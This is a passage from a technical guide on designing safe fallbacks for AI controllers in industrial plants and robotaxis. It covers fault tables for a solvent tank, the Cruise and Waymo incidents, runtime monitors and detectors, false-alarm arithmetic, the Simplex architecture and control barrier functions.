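| Mode | Fault | First action | Time limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2.0 m | The AI or its network link fails | A PID controller beside the tank takes over | None while the gauge and valve work | An operator decides whether to restart the AI |
| Normal, 2.0 m | The level gauge fails | Inflow goes to 0.5 cubic metres a minute | 30 minutes | An operator measures the level by hand, or stops both flows |
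| Normal, 2.0 m | The inlet valve loses power | The spring shuts the valve | 15 minutes | Operators shut down the downstream process |
| Normal, 2.0 m | The whole site loses power | The spring shuts the valve and the outlet pump stops | None from the level | An operator checks the tank before restarting |
| Refill, 1.0 m | The level gauge fails | Inflow drops to 1 cubic metre a minute | 30 minutes | An operator measures the level by hand, or stops both flows |
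| High level, 3.4 m | The inlet valve jams open | The safety valve shuts | 29 minutes | Operators shut down the downstream process |

Losing power across the whole site leaves the tank safer than losing it at one valve, because the outflow stops as well. This is true only if the outflow needs the pump. If solvent can drain by gravity, the 15-minute limit applies, and the operators have to meet it without screens or lights.

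A gauge failure also calls for different actions at 1.0 m and at 2.0 m. Shutting the inlet during a refill would leave 5 minutes, whereas an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute keeps the level steady if the outflow is running and leaves 30 minutes if it isn't. The controller's response therefore has to depend on which mode it is in when the gauge fails. The row applies only to a gauge that fails visibly. A gauge that sticks and keeps sending a plausible number, as at Buncefield, triggers none of these actions.

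The table needs rows for combinations of faults that a single event, such as a power cut, flood or fire, could cause. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks together, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A driverless taxi might be set to contact a remote assistant when a signal is dark and to stop when it loses its connection. Each response may be sensible alone, but together they could leave the car standing at a dark intersection with nobody to help it.

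### Pulling over: the Cruise collision

Choosing a safe state is hard for automated road vehicles because a car surrounded by traffic has no obviously harmless condition to go to. Engineers call its fallback a *minimal risk condition*. The term overstates the safety required, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. SAE J3016, the recommended practice that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. The car might stop in its lane or pull over to the side first. A vehicle may need this fallback even when nothing has broken. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that a police detour can take an automated truck outside the conditions it was designed for, so that it may have to move to a minimal risk condition.

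On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again one twentieth of a second later because its software had classified the collision as a side impact and begun to pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which put the car into a degraded mode. It might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

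The manoeuvre would have had little benefit even if nobody had been under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found a location error had kept the car from identifying that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

The car's stop in its lane lasted only a twentieth of a second, but it was a better safe state than the one the car then tried to reach by pulling over. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. This seems right, because waiting a few more seconds in the lane would have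 done very little harm, while moving without knowing what was under the car could do terrible harm. Each further step after a stop therefore needs its own conditions, which the system must check when the step is due.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a table listing only broken components would have had no row for this crash. "Collision detected, position of the other party unknown" deserves its own row. Koopman thinks earlier public criticism of cars stranded in traffic may have led the designers to favor clearing the lane quickly.

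Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which records Cruise's statement that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. But Cruise has since ceased operations, and none of its driverless software is on public roads.

### Waiting for help: the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

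In a fuller account to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

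SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo.

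It is sensible for one car to wait half a minute at a dark traffic signal for a remote agent's second opinion. But all the cars relied on the same pool of agents, and a power cut made many of them need an agent at once. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until an agent responds. This safe state therefore had no time limit or next step, and each car stood in the road longer as the queue grew. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. A designer would do better to calculate the time limit for the whole fleet than for a single car.

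After waiting two minutes, a car could then leave the intersection and park if its path is clear and it has not detected a collision. The same table can cover both Cruise's car, which moved too soon, and Waymo's, which waited too long. After a collision, standing still is tolerable for minutes, and the car needs a person's confirmation to move. At a dark traffic signal with an ambulance approaching, it may be tolerable to stand still for only seconds.

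Waymo chose to make its cars wait for remote staff less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals during a regionwide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In effect, the cars now keep driving instead of handing the decision to a person. The 7,000 crossings offer some support for this change, but an agent had confirmed some of them, so they are weaker evidence for cars that cross without asking.

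The change also deals only with dark traffic signals. An earthquake or a flood could produce a different surge of requests. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants rules that guarantee backup remote operations for such events. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, so outsiders can't estimate how large a surge it could handle.

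Later events support the concern. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock in San Francisco and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). A stationary car still uses energy, so it can wait only for a limited time, and once its battery is flat it can't take any further fallback action. In November 2026, heavy rain stranded several cars and Waymo halted the service for a day. The following week it suspended the service before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

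Stopping early means fewer rides, but it lets the cars reach a depot, where they can stay as long as necessary without blocking anyone. Once the streets have flooded, a car may not be able to get there. Some safe states are available only before the trouble starts, so the table also needs rows for forecasts and warnings.

Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official order. A car that can only wait for a remote agent would have trouble following that instruction.

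### Equipment that must keep running

Shutting off part of an electricity network is itself harmful. A fire caused the San Francisco outage, but an AI that disconnected the same substation as a precaution would have affected the city in much the same way, with dark traffic signals, failing phone networks and delayed emergency crews. Cutting power may protect the transformers, but it endangers the people who depend on them.

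Sharma and Pursiainen would allow an AI to balance load on a grid without prior human approval. Such an AI needs a fallback that keeps electricity flowing. Conventional control is the natural choice, perhaps with larger reserves and less efficient settings than the AI would use. If supply still cannot meet demand, operators can disconnect some customers to avoid losing the whole network. These disconnections have a time limit, since batteries at phone masts run down and hospital generators need fuel. The designer has to decide beforehand which customers lose power, for how long, and who reconnects them.

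## Detecting when the AI should lose control

The solvent tank now has a first action for each fault, but something has to trigger it. If the level gauge sticks at 2.0 m and nothing detects the fault, the AI carries on as before and the planned response is never used. A *monitor* is a component that checks the AI and can take control away from it. It can fail by missing a fault or by causing a spurious trip, which is a move to the safe state when nothing is wrong. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that detectors that catch more faults also tend to raise more false alarms.

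### Inputs, internal state and outputs

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. *Environment monitors* check that the AI's inputs and surroundings stay within the conditions its designers specified. *Health monitors* check the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty. *Behaviour monitors* check its outputs against fixed bounds.

An environment monitor is easy to build when the condition is a number, such as a temperature. A condition such as "good light" is harder to monitor, because deciding whether a photograph meets it takes image analysis. Adelard suggests specifying narrower conditions that software can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing lamps. Even then, the AI may perform badly in permitted conditions that its training data hardly covered. Nothing measures the outflow on the tank, so a flow meter on the outlet pipe would probably be a better investment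 than a sophisticated detector that tries to infer the outflow from the level.

A health monitor may use the confidence score an AI produces with its output, or test whether the output stays stable when the input changes slightly. Such a monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so one flaw can affect both the AI and the monitor.

A designer can build a behaviour monitor without knowing how the AI works, but nobody can list every wrong output of a complex system for the monitor to catch. The monitor also misses an AI that fails to react when the outflow stops, so the designer has to monitor the plant too.

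Adelard also distinguishes the region in which the plant is safe from the region in which tests have shown that the AI works. The operating envelope, which defines the conditions under which the AI may act and the actions it may take, should lie inside both. The tank is safe up to 4.0 m, but if engineers have tested the AI only up to 3.2 m, the existing ban on increasing the inflow at 3.0 m or more starts at about the right level.

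### Timers, limits and second sensors

A heartbeat timer is a very simple check and one of the most useful. The AI's software sends a signal every few seconds, and a separate timer takes control away if the signal stops. This catches a crashed computer or a broken network link, but not an AI that is running normally and giving bad commands. The signal should come from the same loop that calculates the commands, since a separate program could keep sending it after the model has frozen.

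Limits on value and rate of change catch physically impossible readings. The tank's level can rise by at most 0.3 m a minute and fall by at most 0.1 m, so two gauge readings taken 10 seconds apart should show a rise of no more than 0.05 m or a fall of no more than about 0.02 m, plus an allowance for noise. A larger change means the gauge is faulty.

A stuck gauge passes both tests, but the flow into the tank can sometimes reveal it. When the AI raises the inflow to 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the level should rise by at least 0.05 m a minute, because the outflow is normally no more than 1 cubic metre a minute. If the gauge still reads 2.0 m four minutes later, either it has stuck or the valve hasn't opened, and either is a good reason to take control from the AI. This check doesn't work in steady running, because a stuck gauge and a working one give the same reading. *Runtime Assurance Under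 Measurement Attack* (2026) stresses that no monitor can distinguish between situations that produce identical measurements.

A second gauge lets the monitor compare two measurements. If the outflow stops while the inflow is 1, the two gauges differ by 0.1 m after one minute, which leaves 19 minutes before the tank overflows. With two gauges, the monitor can tell that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the reading that the majority agree on. The gauges must not share a power supply or a weakness, such as giving false readings in foam, because a common-cause failure could then disable them all.

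Simple limits on sensor readings perform surprisingly well compared with learned detectors. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a test. The simplest method flags any sensor reading more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It was more accurate on 16 of the 17 listed faults than an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly.

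The best method overall was a set of linear regressions that compares sensors by predicting each one from all the others. For a change in the condenser's cooling water, it reached 99.7 percent accuracy, compared with 41 percent for plain limits. But it stayed below 70 percent on five other faults, and these results leave out the three hardest faults, which can still occur in a real plant. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), researchers widely regard those three as undetectable and routinely exclude them from comparisons.

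Plain limits also produce more false alarms as the number of variables grows. A normally distributed reading falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27 percent of the time. The simulated plant has 53 variables, so if they varied independently, about 13 percent of samples would contain at least one false flag. With a sample every three minutes, a false alarm would occur roughly every 22 minutes.

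### Why confidence is not a probability of being right

Suppose a neural network classifies the tank's condition as "normal", "outflow stopped" or "gauge stuck", and reports "normal" with 94 percent confidence. An operator could easily take this to mean that the network is right 94 times out of 100. The number comes from a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores *z* into percentages:

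confidence in answer *i* = e^(z_i) ÷ the sum of e^(z_j) over all the answers

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 94 percent confidence in the first answer. If every raw score doubled, to 8, 2 and 0, the network would choose the same answers and be right just as often, but its confidence would rise to 99.7 percent. The formula guarantees only that the percentages are positive and add up to 100. Because it divides the full 100 percent among the listed answers, a leaking tank would still get one of the three labels, even if none of them describes a leak.

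A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Engineers can adjust a network's scores by comparing them with known outcomes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes an image network whose scores were too close to 0 and 1, so recalibration had to make them less extreme. However, scores can lose their calibration when conditions no longer resemble the training data, which is when monitoring depends on it most.

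How far a model's confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions depends on what is unfamiliar. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared visibly damaged images, such as blurred ones, with clean images of unfamiliar subtypes, such as a new kind of vehicle. At the same loss of accuracy, average confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points for the damaged images but only 9.9 for the unfamiliar subtypes. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) describe failures in software that predicts the movement of traffic, in which accuracy collapses while the forecasts stay plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise.

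Adelard advises against treating such scores as probabilities or basing reliability calculations on them. They can still help pick out doubtful cases for a second check, as long as a high score never cancels another alarm.

### Tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* is designed to identify inputs unlike the training data, regardless of the AI's confidence. Most detectors are statistical models of that data, so gaps in the data affect them too.

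Unfamiliar images are hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 655 pictures of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories in a standard image collection. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, every detector also accepted at least 51 percent of the unfamiliar ones. The test is deliberately difficult, because the pictures come from the collection itself, where people had wrongly given them one of the 1,000 labels. But an AI in a plant may also meet new conditions that look familiar to experienced staff.

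*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a controller that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The table below gives the result of the best detector for each fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings the detector would flag if set to catch 95 percent of abnormal ones. The delay comes from a separate test that used normal flights to set the alarm threshold, and the maximum delay is 334 steps.

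| Fault | False-alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Sudden change in how the craft responds | 17% | 297 steps |
| Gradual drift in how it responds | 49% | 326 steps |
| Stuck engine control | 51% | 45 steps |
| Readings that arrive late | 85% | 323 steps |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal value that is out of date. A delay close to 334 steps means the detector often never raised the alarm. No single detector was best for every kind of fault, so a designer who could install only one would get worse results than the table suggests. For the sudden change, another detector separated normal from abnormal readings almost as well and raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. The experiment covers one simulated task with 20 flights per fault, so the differences between kinds of fault are more useful than the exact percentages.

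Results on a real robot are more encouraging. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on simulated movements of a humanoid robot and set its thresholds from three one-minute normal runs of the real one. Together with a simple range check, it flagged 56 of 63 abnormal runs and one of 15 normal runs. Three older detectors caught fewer than 30 percent of the abnormal runs. However, one false alarm in 15 runs is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 30 percent, and the longest run lasted only ten minutes, while a chemical plant may run for months.

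Simulator tests can mislead a buyer about a detector's error rates on a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to data from a simulated chemical process and from a real liquid-sodium facility. Detectors that ranked high on one dataset tended to rank high on the other, but their detection rates did not carry over. A buyer can therefore use published comparisons to choose candidates, but has to measure error rates on the plant itself.

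The measurements should also cover each operating mode. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated plant with several products, a single detector for all products did worse than a separate detector for each, because the single detector had to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal. In the tank, a steady rise in the level is normal during a refill but suspicious at other times.

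Even a combination of monitors can miss more than half of an AI's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle, the second checks the image for unusual brightness and similar properties, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network. The network was wrong on 20 percent of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors caught 48 percent of these errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18 percent of the images that the monitors accepted.

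These monitors were simple, and some rejections were correct by design because the aircraft was outside the approach conditions specified for the system. The third monitor did better on its own, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the images. But when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, it caught only 6 percent of the errors, whereas the second monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues rightly argue that the monitors cover different problems, but they also conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

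Adelard advises against relying heavily on out-of-distribution detectors at present, and these tests support that advice. A designer can add one to the tank, but should assume in the hazard analysis that it will miss some faults.

### How many alarms are real

Published tests usually give the chance of error for one reading or one image. A monitor in a plant takes so many readings that even a tiny chance matters. If the tank's monitor checks every 10 seconds, it makes 360,000 checks in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Suppose it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks:

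false alarms = 360,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3.6

Suppose also that one real fault occurs in that time and that the monitor has a 90 percent chance of catching it. The expected number of real alarms is then 0.9, so the share of alarms that are real is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3.6) = 20 percent

A monitor that caught every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 22 percent, because faults are so much rarer than checks. Reducing false alarms to one in 400,000 checks would help more, raising that share to half. A detector set to reject 5 percent of familiar inputs, as in the image test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, would raise 18,000 false alarms in 1,000 hours, or one every 3 minutes 20 seconds.

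The usual remedy is to wait for a second reading. If errors on successive readings are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is one in 10 billion, and the tank would have a false trip about once in 3,000 years. That figure is not credible, because condensation on the sensor that disturbs one reading will probably disturb the next. If one false alarm in ten lasts until the second reading, 0.36 false alarms remain per 1,000 hours, and about 71 percent of confirmed alarms are real, provided the real fault also persists. This is still a large improvement. A second reading from a different type of sensor would be better, because fewer disturbances would affect both.

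Waiting for confirmation adds 10 seconds, during which the tank can rise by 0.05 m. If the fault begins just after a check, confirmation can take up to 20 seconds, and the tank can rise by 0.1 m. This delay matters little at 2.0 m, where the tank would take at least 6 minutes 40 seconds to overflow. At 3.9 m, it could overflow in 20 seconds, which is as long as confirmation can take.

A designer can limit the chance of false alarms over the whole run instead of limiting the error rate of each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) develops such a method, which designers can tune for either quicker detection early in the run or greater caution.

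### Setting the threshold from the costs

Whether 20 percent is good enough depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the cost of missing a real fault and *S* the cost of a spurious trip. Tripping is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the alarm is greater:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

If an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real, the system should trip when a missed fault would do more than four times as much harm as a spurious trip. This is almost certainly the case when the fault could cause a solvent spill, so an automatic system should often act on alarms that are probably false.

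Designers can use the same reasoning to set the monitor's sensitivity. The table below assumes one real fault in 1,000 hours and uses invented but plausible detection rates. Each spurious trip counts as one unit, so the total is the number of spurious trips plus *M* times the chance of missing the fault.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault | Total if *M* = 10 | Total if *M* = 100 | Total if *M* = 1,000 |
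|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.36 | 70% | 3.4 | 30.4 | 300.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 | 90% | 4.6 | 13.6 | 103.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36 | 97% | 36.3 | 39.0 | 66.0 |

Each setting gives the lowest total loss for one of the three values of *M*. The extra alarms from a more sensitive setting are less likely to be real than the average alarm. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 32.4 false alarms and catches only another 7 percent of faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault causes a greater loss than about 460 spurious trips.

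A missed fault leads to a spill only if the later protection also fails. If a spill costs 1,000 units and the separate safety valve prevents 99 out of 100 spills, the expected cost of a miss is 10 units, and the least sensitive setting becomes the best. This holds only if the safety valve and the monitor don't share a fault. A spurious trip can do harm beyond lost production, since restarting a plant carries risks and operators may come to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong.

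*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same trade-off for out-of-distribution detectors. It adds that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a reading under abnormal conditions divided by its probability under normal ones. Calculating this ratio requires knowing what abnormal readings look like. Engineers can learn this by simulating known faults, such as a stopped outflow, but they can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

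### Matching the response to the signal

False alarms are easier to accept when the response is less disruptive. If each alarm on the tank only switches the valve to the PID controller, 3.6 false alarms in 1,000 hours waste a little energy about every 12 days. The owner would soon want to disable the monitor if each alarm shut down the downstream process instead.

Eide and Holt apply this principle in their proposal for autonomous robots. A collision, excessive force or a sudden move outside the permitted area triggers the safe transition immediately. A single abnormal score in the robot's continuing assessment permanently reduces the robot's authority only after a second observation or evidence that the score wasn't a measurement error. Signals that are seldom right trigger responses that cause little disruption. The tank could use a similar scheme.

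| Signal | What it establishes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An independent sensor detects the level at which the safety valve must shut | The tank is close to a hazard | The safety valve shuts at once |
| The heartbeat stops | The AI or its link has failed | The PID controller takes over |
| Two gauges disagree by more than 0.1 m at the normal level | One gauge is wrong, but not which | Inflow goes to 0.5 cubic metres a minute |
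| The detector for unfamiliar inputs gives one alarm | Little | The AI may no longer increase the inflow |
| The same detector gives a second alarm 10 seconds later | The AI may be unreliable | The PID controller takes over |
| Normal readings drift over several weeks | The original tests may no longer apply | Engineers review the AI and its operating envelope |

The detector's first alarm is probably false, but it still immediately prevents increases for 10 seconds. This does almost no harm, and it stops the AI from making matters worse while the monitor waits for the second reading.

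Such a scheme works only if a component can report when it has no reliable value. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that components explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status when data are missing or uncertainty is too high. If a gauge loses its signal but keeps sending its last value, the monitor can't detect the fault. If it sends "no reading" instead, the tank can switch to its preset inflow without waiting for a detector to find the fault.

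## Switching automatically to a fallback controller

Several of the planned responses for the solvent tank switch control of the inlet valve to a PID controller. This helps only if it can still prevent a spill when it takes over. The PID controller has plenty of time when the solvent level is 2.5 m, but if the level is 3.95 m with the inlet fully open and the outflow stopped, the tank spills 10 seconds later, long before the valve can close. The designer therefore has to find the *switching boundary*, the last condition at which switching to the fallback controller still prevents harm.

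### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for automatic fallback is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and others developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade control software in running systems, and Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An unverified advanced controller normally runs the equipment, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch monitors the equipment and hands over control while the simple controller can still recover.

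*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list, one fast but unverified and the other slow but verified. A small checker confirms that the fast program has only rearranged the items and that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

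Physical equipment is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead judges the resulting state. The switch accepts a command if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. On the tank, the switch accepts an inflow of 1.3 cubic metres a minute if the PID controller could still stop the level in time, even if another inflow would be better.

The Boeing 777 can switch automatically from its complex normal flight software to a second controller that uses control laws from the older 747. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

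The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS always uses this manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

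Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify. Faults in the unverified controller must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the design allows for. On the tank, the first property is a good reason to run the PID controller on its own hardware. A second copy of the AI would be a poor fallback even on separate hardware. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies can share design faults, which is why Simplex pairs controllers that work in different ways.

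Newer systems apply the same pattern to AI agents. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, with thresholds set by testing. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which AI agents propose actions, a rules engine acts as the switch, and conventional physics software is the verified component.

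In Simplex, the fallback controller only has to keep the plant safe. It can waste steam or lead the plant into an orderly shutdown, so it is much easier to build than a controller that does the AI's job. Simplex is therefore not ruled out at Yokkaichi, even though no conventional controller had ever managed the AI's two valves there.

### Recoverable states and the switching boundary

Equipment can be within all its limits and still be certain to exceed one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. The *recoverable states* are those from which the fallback controller can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback, since a car with better brakes can recover from more states.

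The designer finds the tank's switching boundary by working backwards from 3.8 m, the level at which the separate safety system trips. The fallback should stop the level from rising that far, because shutting the safety valve disrupts the plant. In the worst case, the inlet is fully open, the outflow has stopped and the level rises by 0.3 m a minute.

| Allowance | Calculation | Remaining level |
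|---|---|---|
| Safety system trips | | 3.800 m |
| Its sensor may read too high | 0.05 m | 3.750 m |
| The fallback's sensor may read too low | 0.05 m | 3.700 m |
| Delay of 15 seconds before the valve starts to move | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 m | 3.625 m |
| Valve closes over 60 seconds | 0.3 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.150 m | 3.475 m |

The delay is up to 10 seconds until the monitor's next check, plus 5 seconds to switch. The last row divides by two because the flow falls steadily from full to zero, so its average is half the maximum. The fallback must therefore take over by 3.475 m, and a designer might set the switch at 3.4 m. Even if the switch's sensor reads 0.05 m too low, the level then peaks at 3.675 m.

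The small margin is enough to let the switch wait for a second reading. The extra 10 seconds would lower the boundary to 3.425 m, which is still just above the 3.4 m switching level. But some valves let through nearly the full flow until they are almost shut. With full flow for the whole 60 seconds, the level would rise by 0.3 m during closing and the boundary would drop to 3.325 m, so a switch at 3.4 m would be too late. The designer therefore has to measure how the actual valve closes.

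The boundary also depends on the inflow at the time. At an inflow of *q* cubic metres a minute, the delay adds 0.025*q* metres. The valve then needs *q* ÷ 3 minutes to close, at an average rise of *q* ÷ 20 metres a minute, so:

latest level for switching = 3.7 − 0.025*q* − *q*² ÷ 60

This gives 3.475 m at full inflow and about 3.66 m at the normal inflow of 1. The square appears for the same reason as in a car's braking distance, where a faster car takes longer to stop and covers more ground in the meantime. A car needs a boundary that changes with its speed, since one fixed for top speed would make it impractical in town. For the tank, a varying boundary would gain less than 0.2 m and rely on an accurate reading of the inflow, so the fixed setting is better.

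The low level needs a boundary too. With the inlet shut, the level drops by 0.1 m a minute. It falls 0.025 m during the same delay and another 0.017 m while the valve opens far enough to match the outflow, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 m. The PID controller must therefore take over by about 0.59 m to keep the level above 0.5 m.

A switching boundary can also be too restrictive. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes laboratory tests with a pendulum on a moving cart, where one controller swings the pendulum up and another balances it. At first, the experimenters switched between them at a boundary calculated from the states in which the balancing controller was stable. That boundary proved too restrictive, and the cart still had plenty of track left to use.

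The designers of Auto GCAS worried that the system might take over too early as well as too late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

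The later the switch, the faster the fallback controller must recover. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing fallback controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course. The calculation for the tank includes this deadline, and a PID controller that is stable but slow to close the valve misses it.

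### Altering the command instead of replacing the controller

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely. A *safety filter* leaves the AI in charge and changes each command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive or zero in the states the filter keeps the system in and negative in the unsafe ones. Every command then has to meet this condition:

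rate of change of *h* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as the system gets closer and is zero at the boundary. A system that starts inside the boundary and always meets the condition therefore never crosses it. If the AI's command fails the condition, the filter picks the nearest command that passes.

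For the tank, *h* can be the distance to 3.4 m, and α(*h*) can be 0.2*h*, with time in minutes. Since nothing measures the outflow, the filter has to assume that it has stopped. The condition then becomes a limit on the inflow:

*q* ≤ 2 × (3.4 − level)

The AI may let in up to 2.8 cubic metres a minute at 2.0 m, 0.8 at 3.0 m and nothing at 3.4 m. If a meter showed an outflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the limit at 3.0 m would rise to 1.8. Unlike a list of permitted commands, this filter also helps when the AI fails to react. If the outflow stops and the AI keeps commanding an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the filter starts to reduce it at 2.9 m.

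Hobbs and colleagues stress that there must always be a command that meets the condition and that the actuator can carry out. Suppose the designer replaced 0.2 with 2 to give the AI more freedom. The inlet could then stay fully open until the level reached 3.25 m, but after that the inflow would have to fall at a rate of 6 cubic metres a minute per minute, twice as fast as the valve can reduce it. The level would cross the boundary even though the formula implies that it can't.

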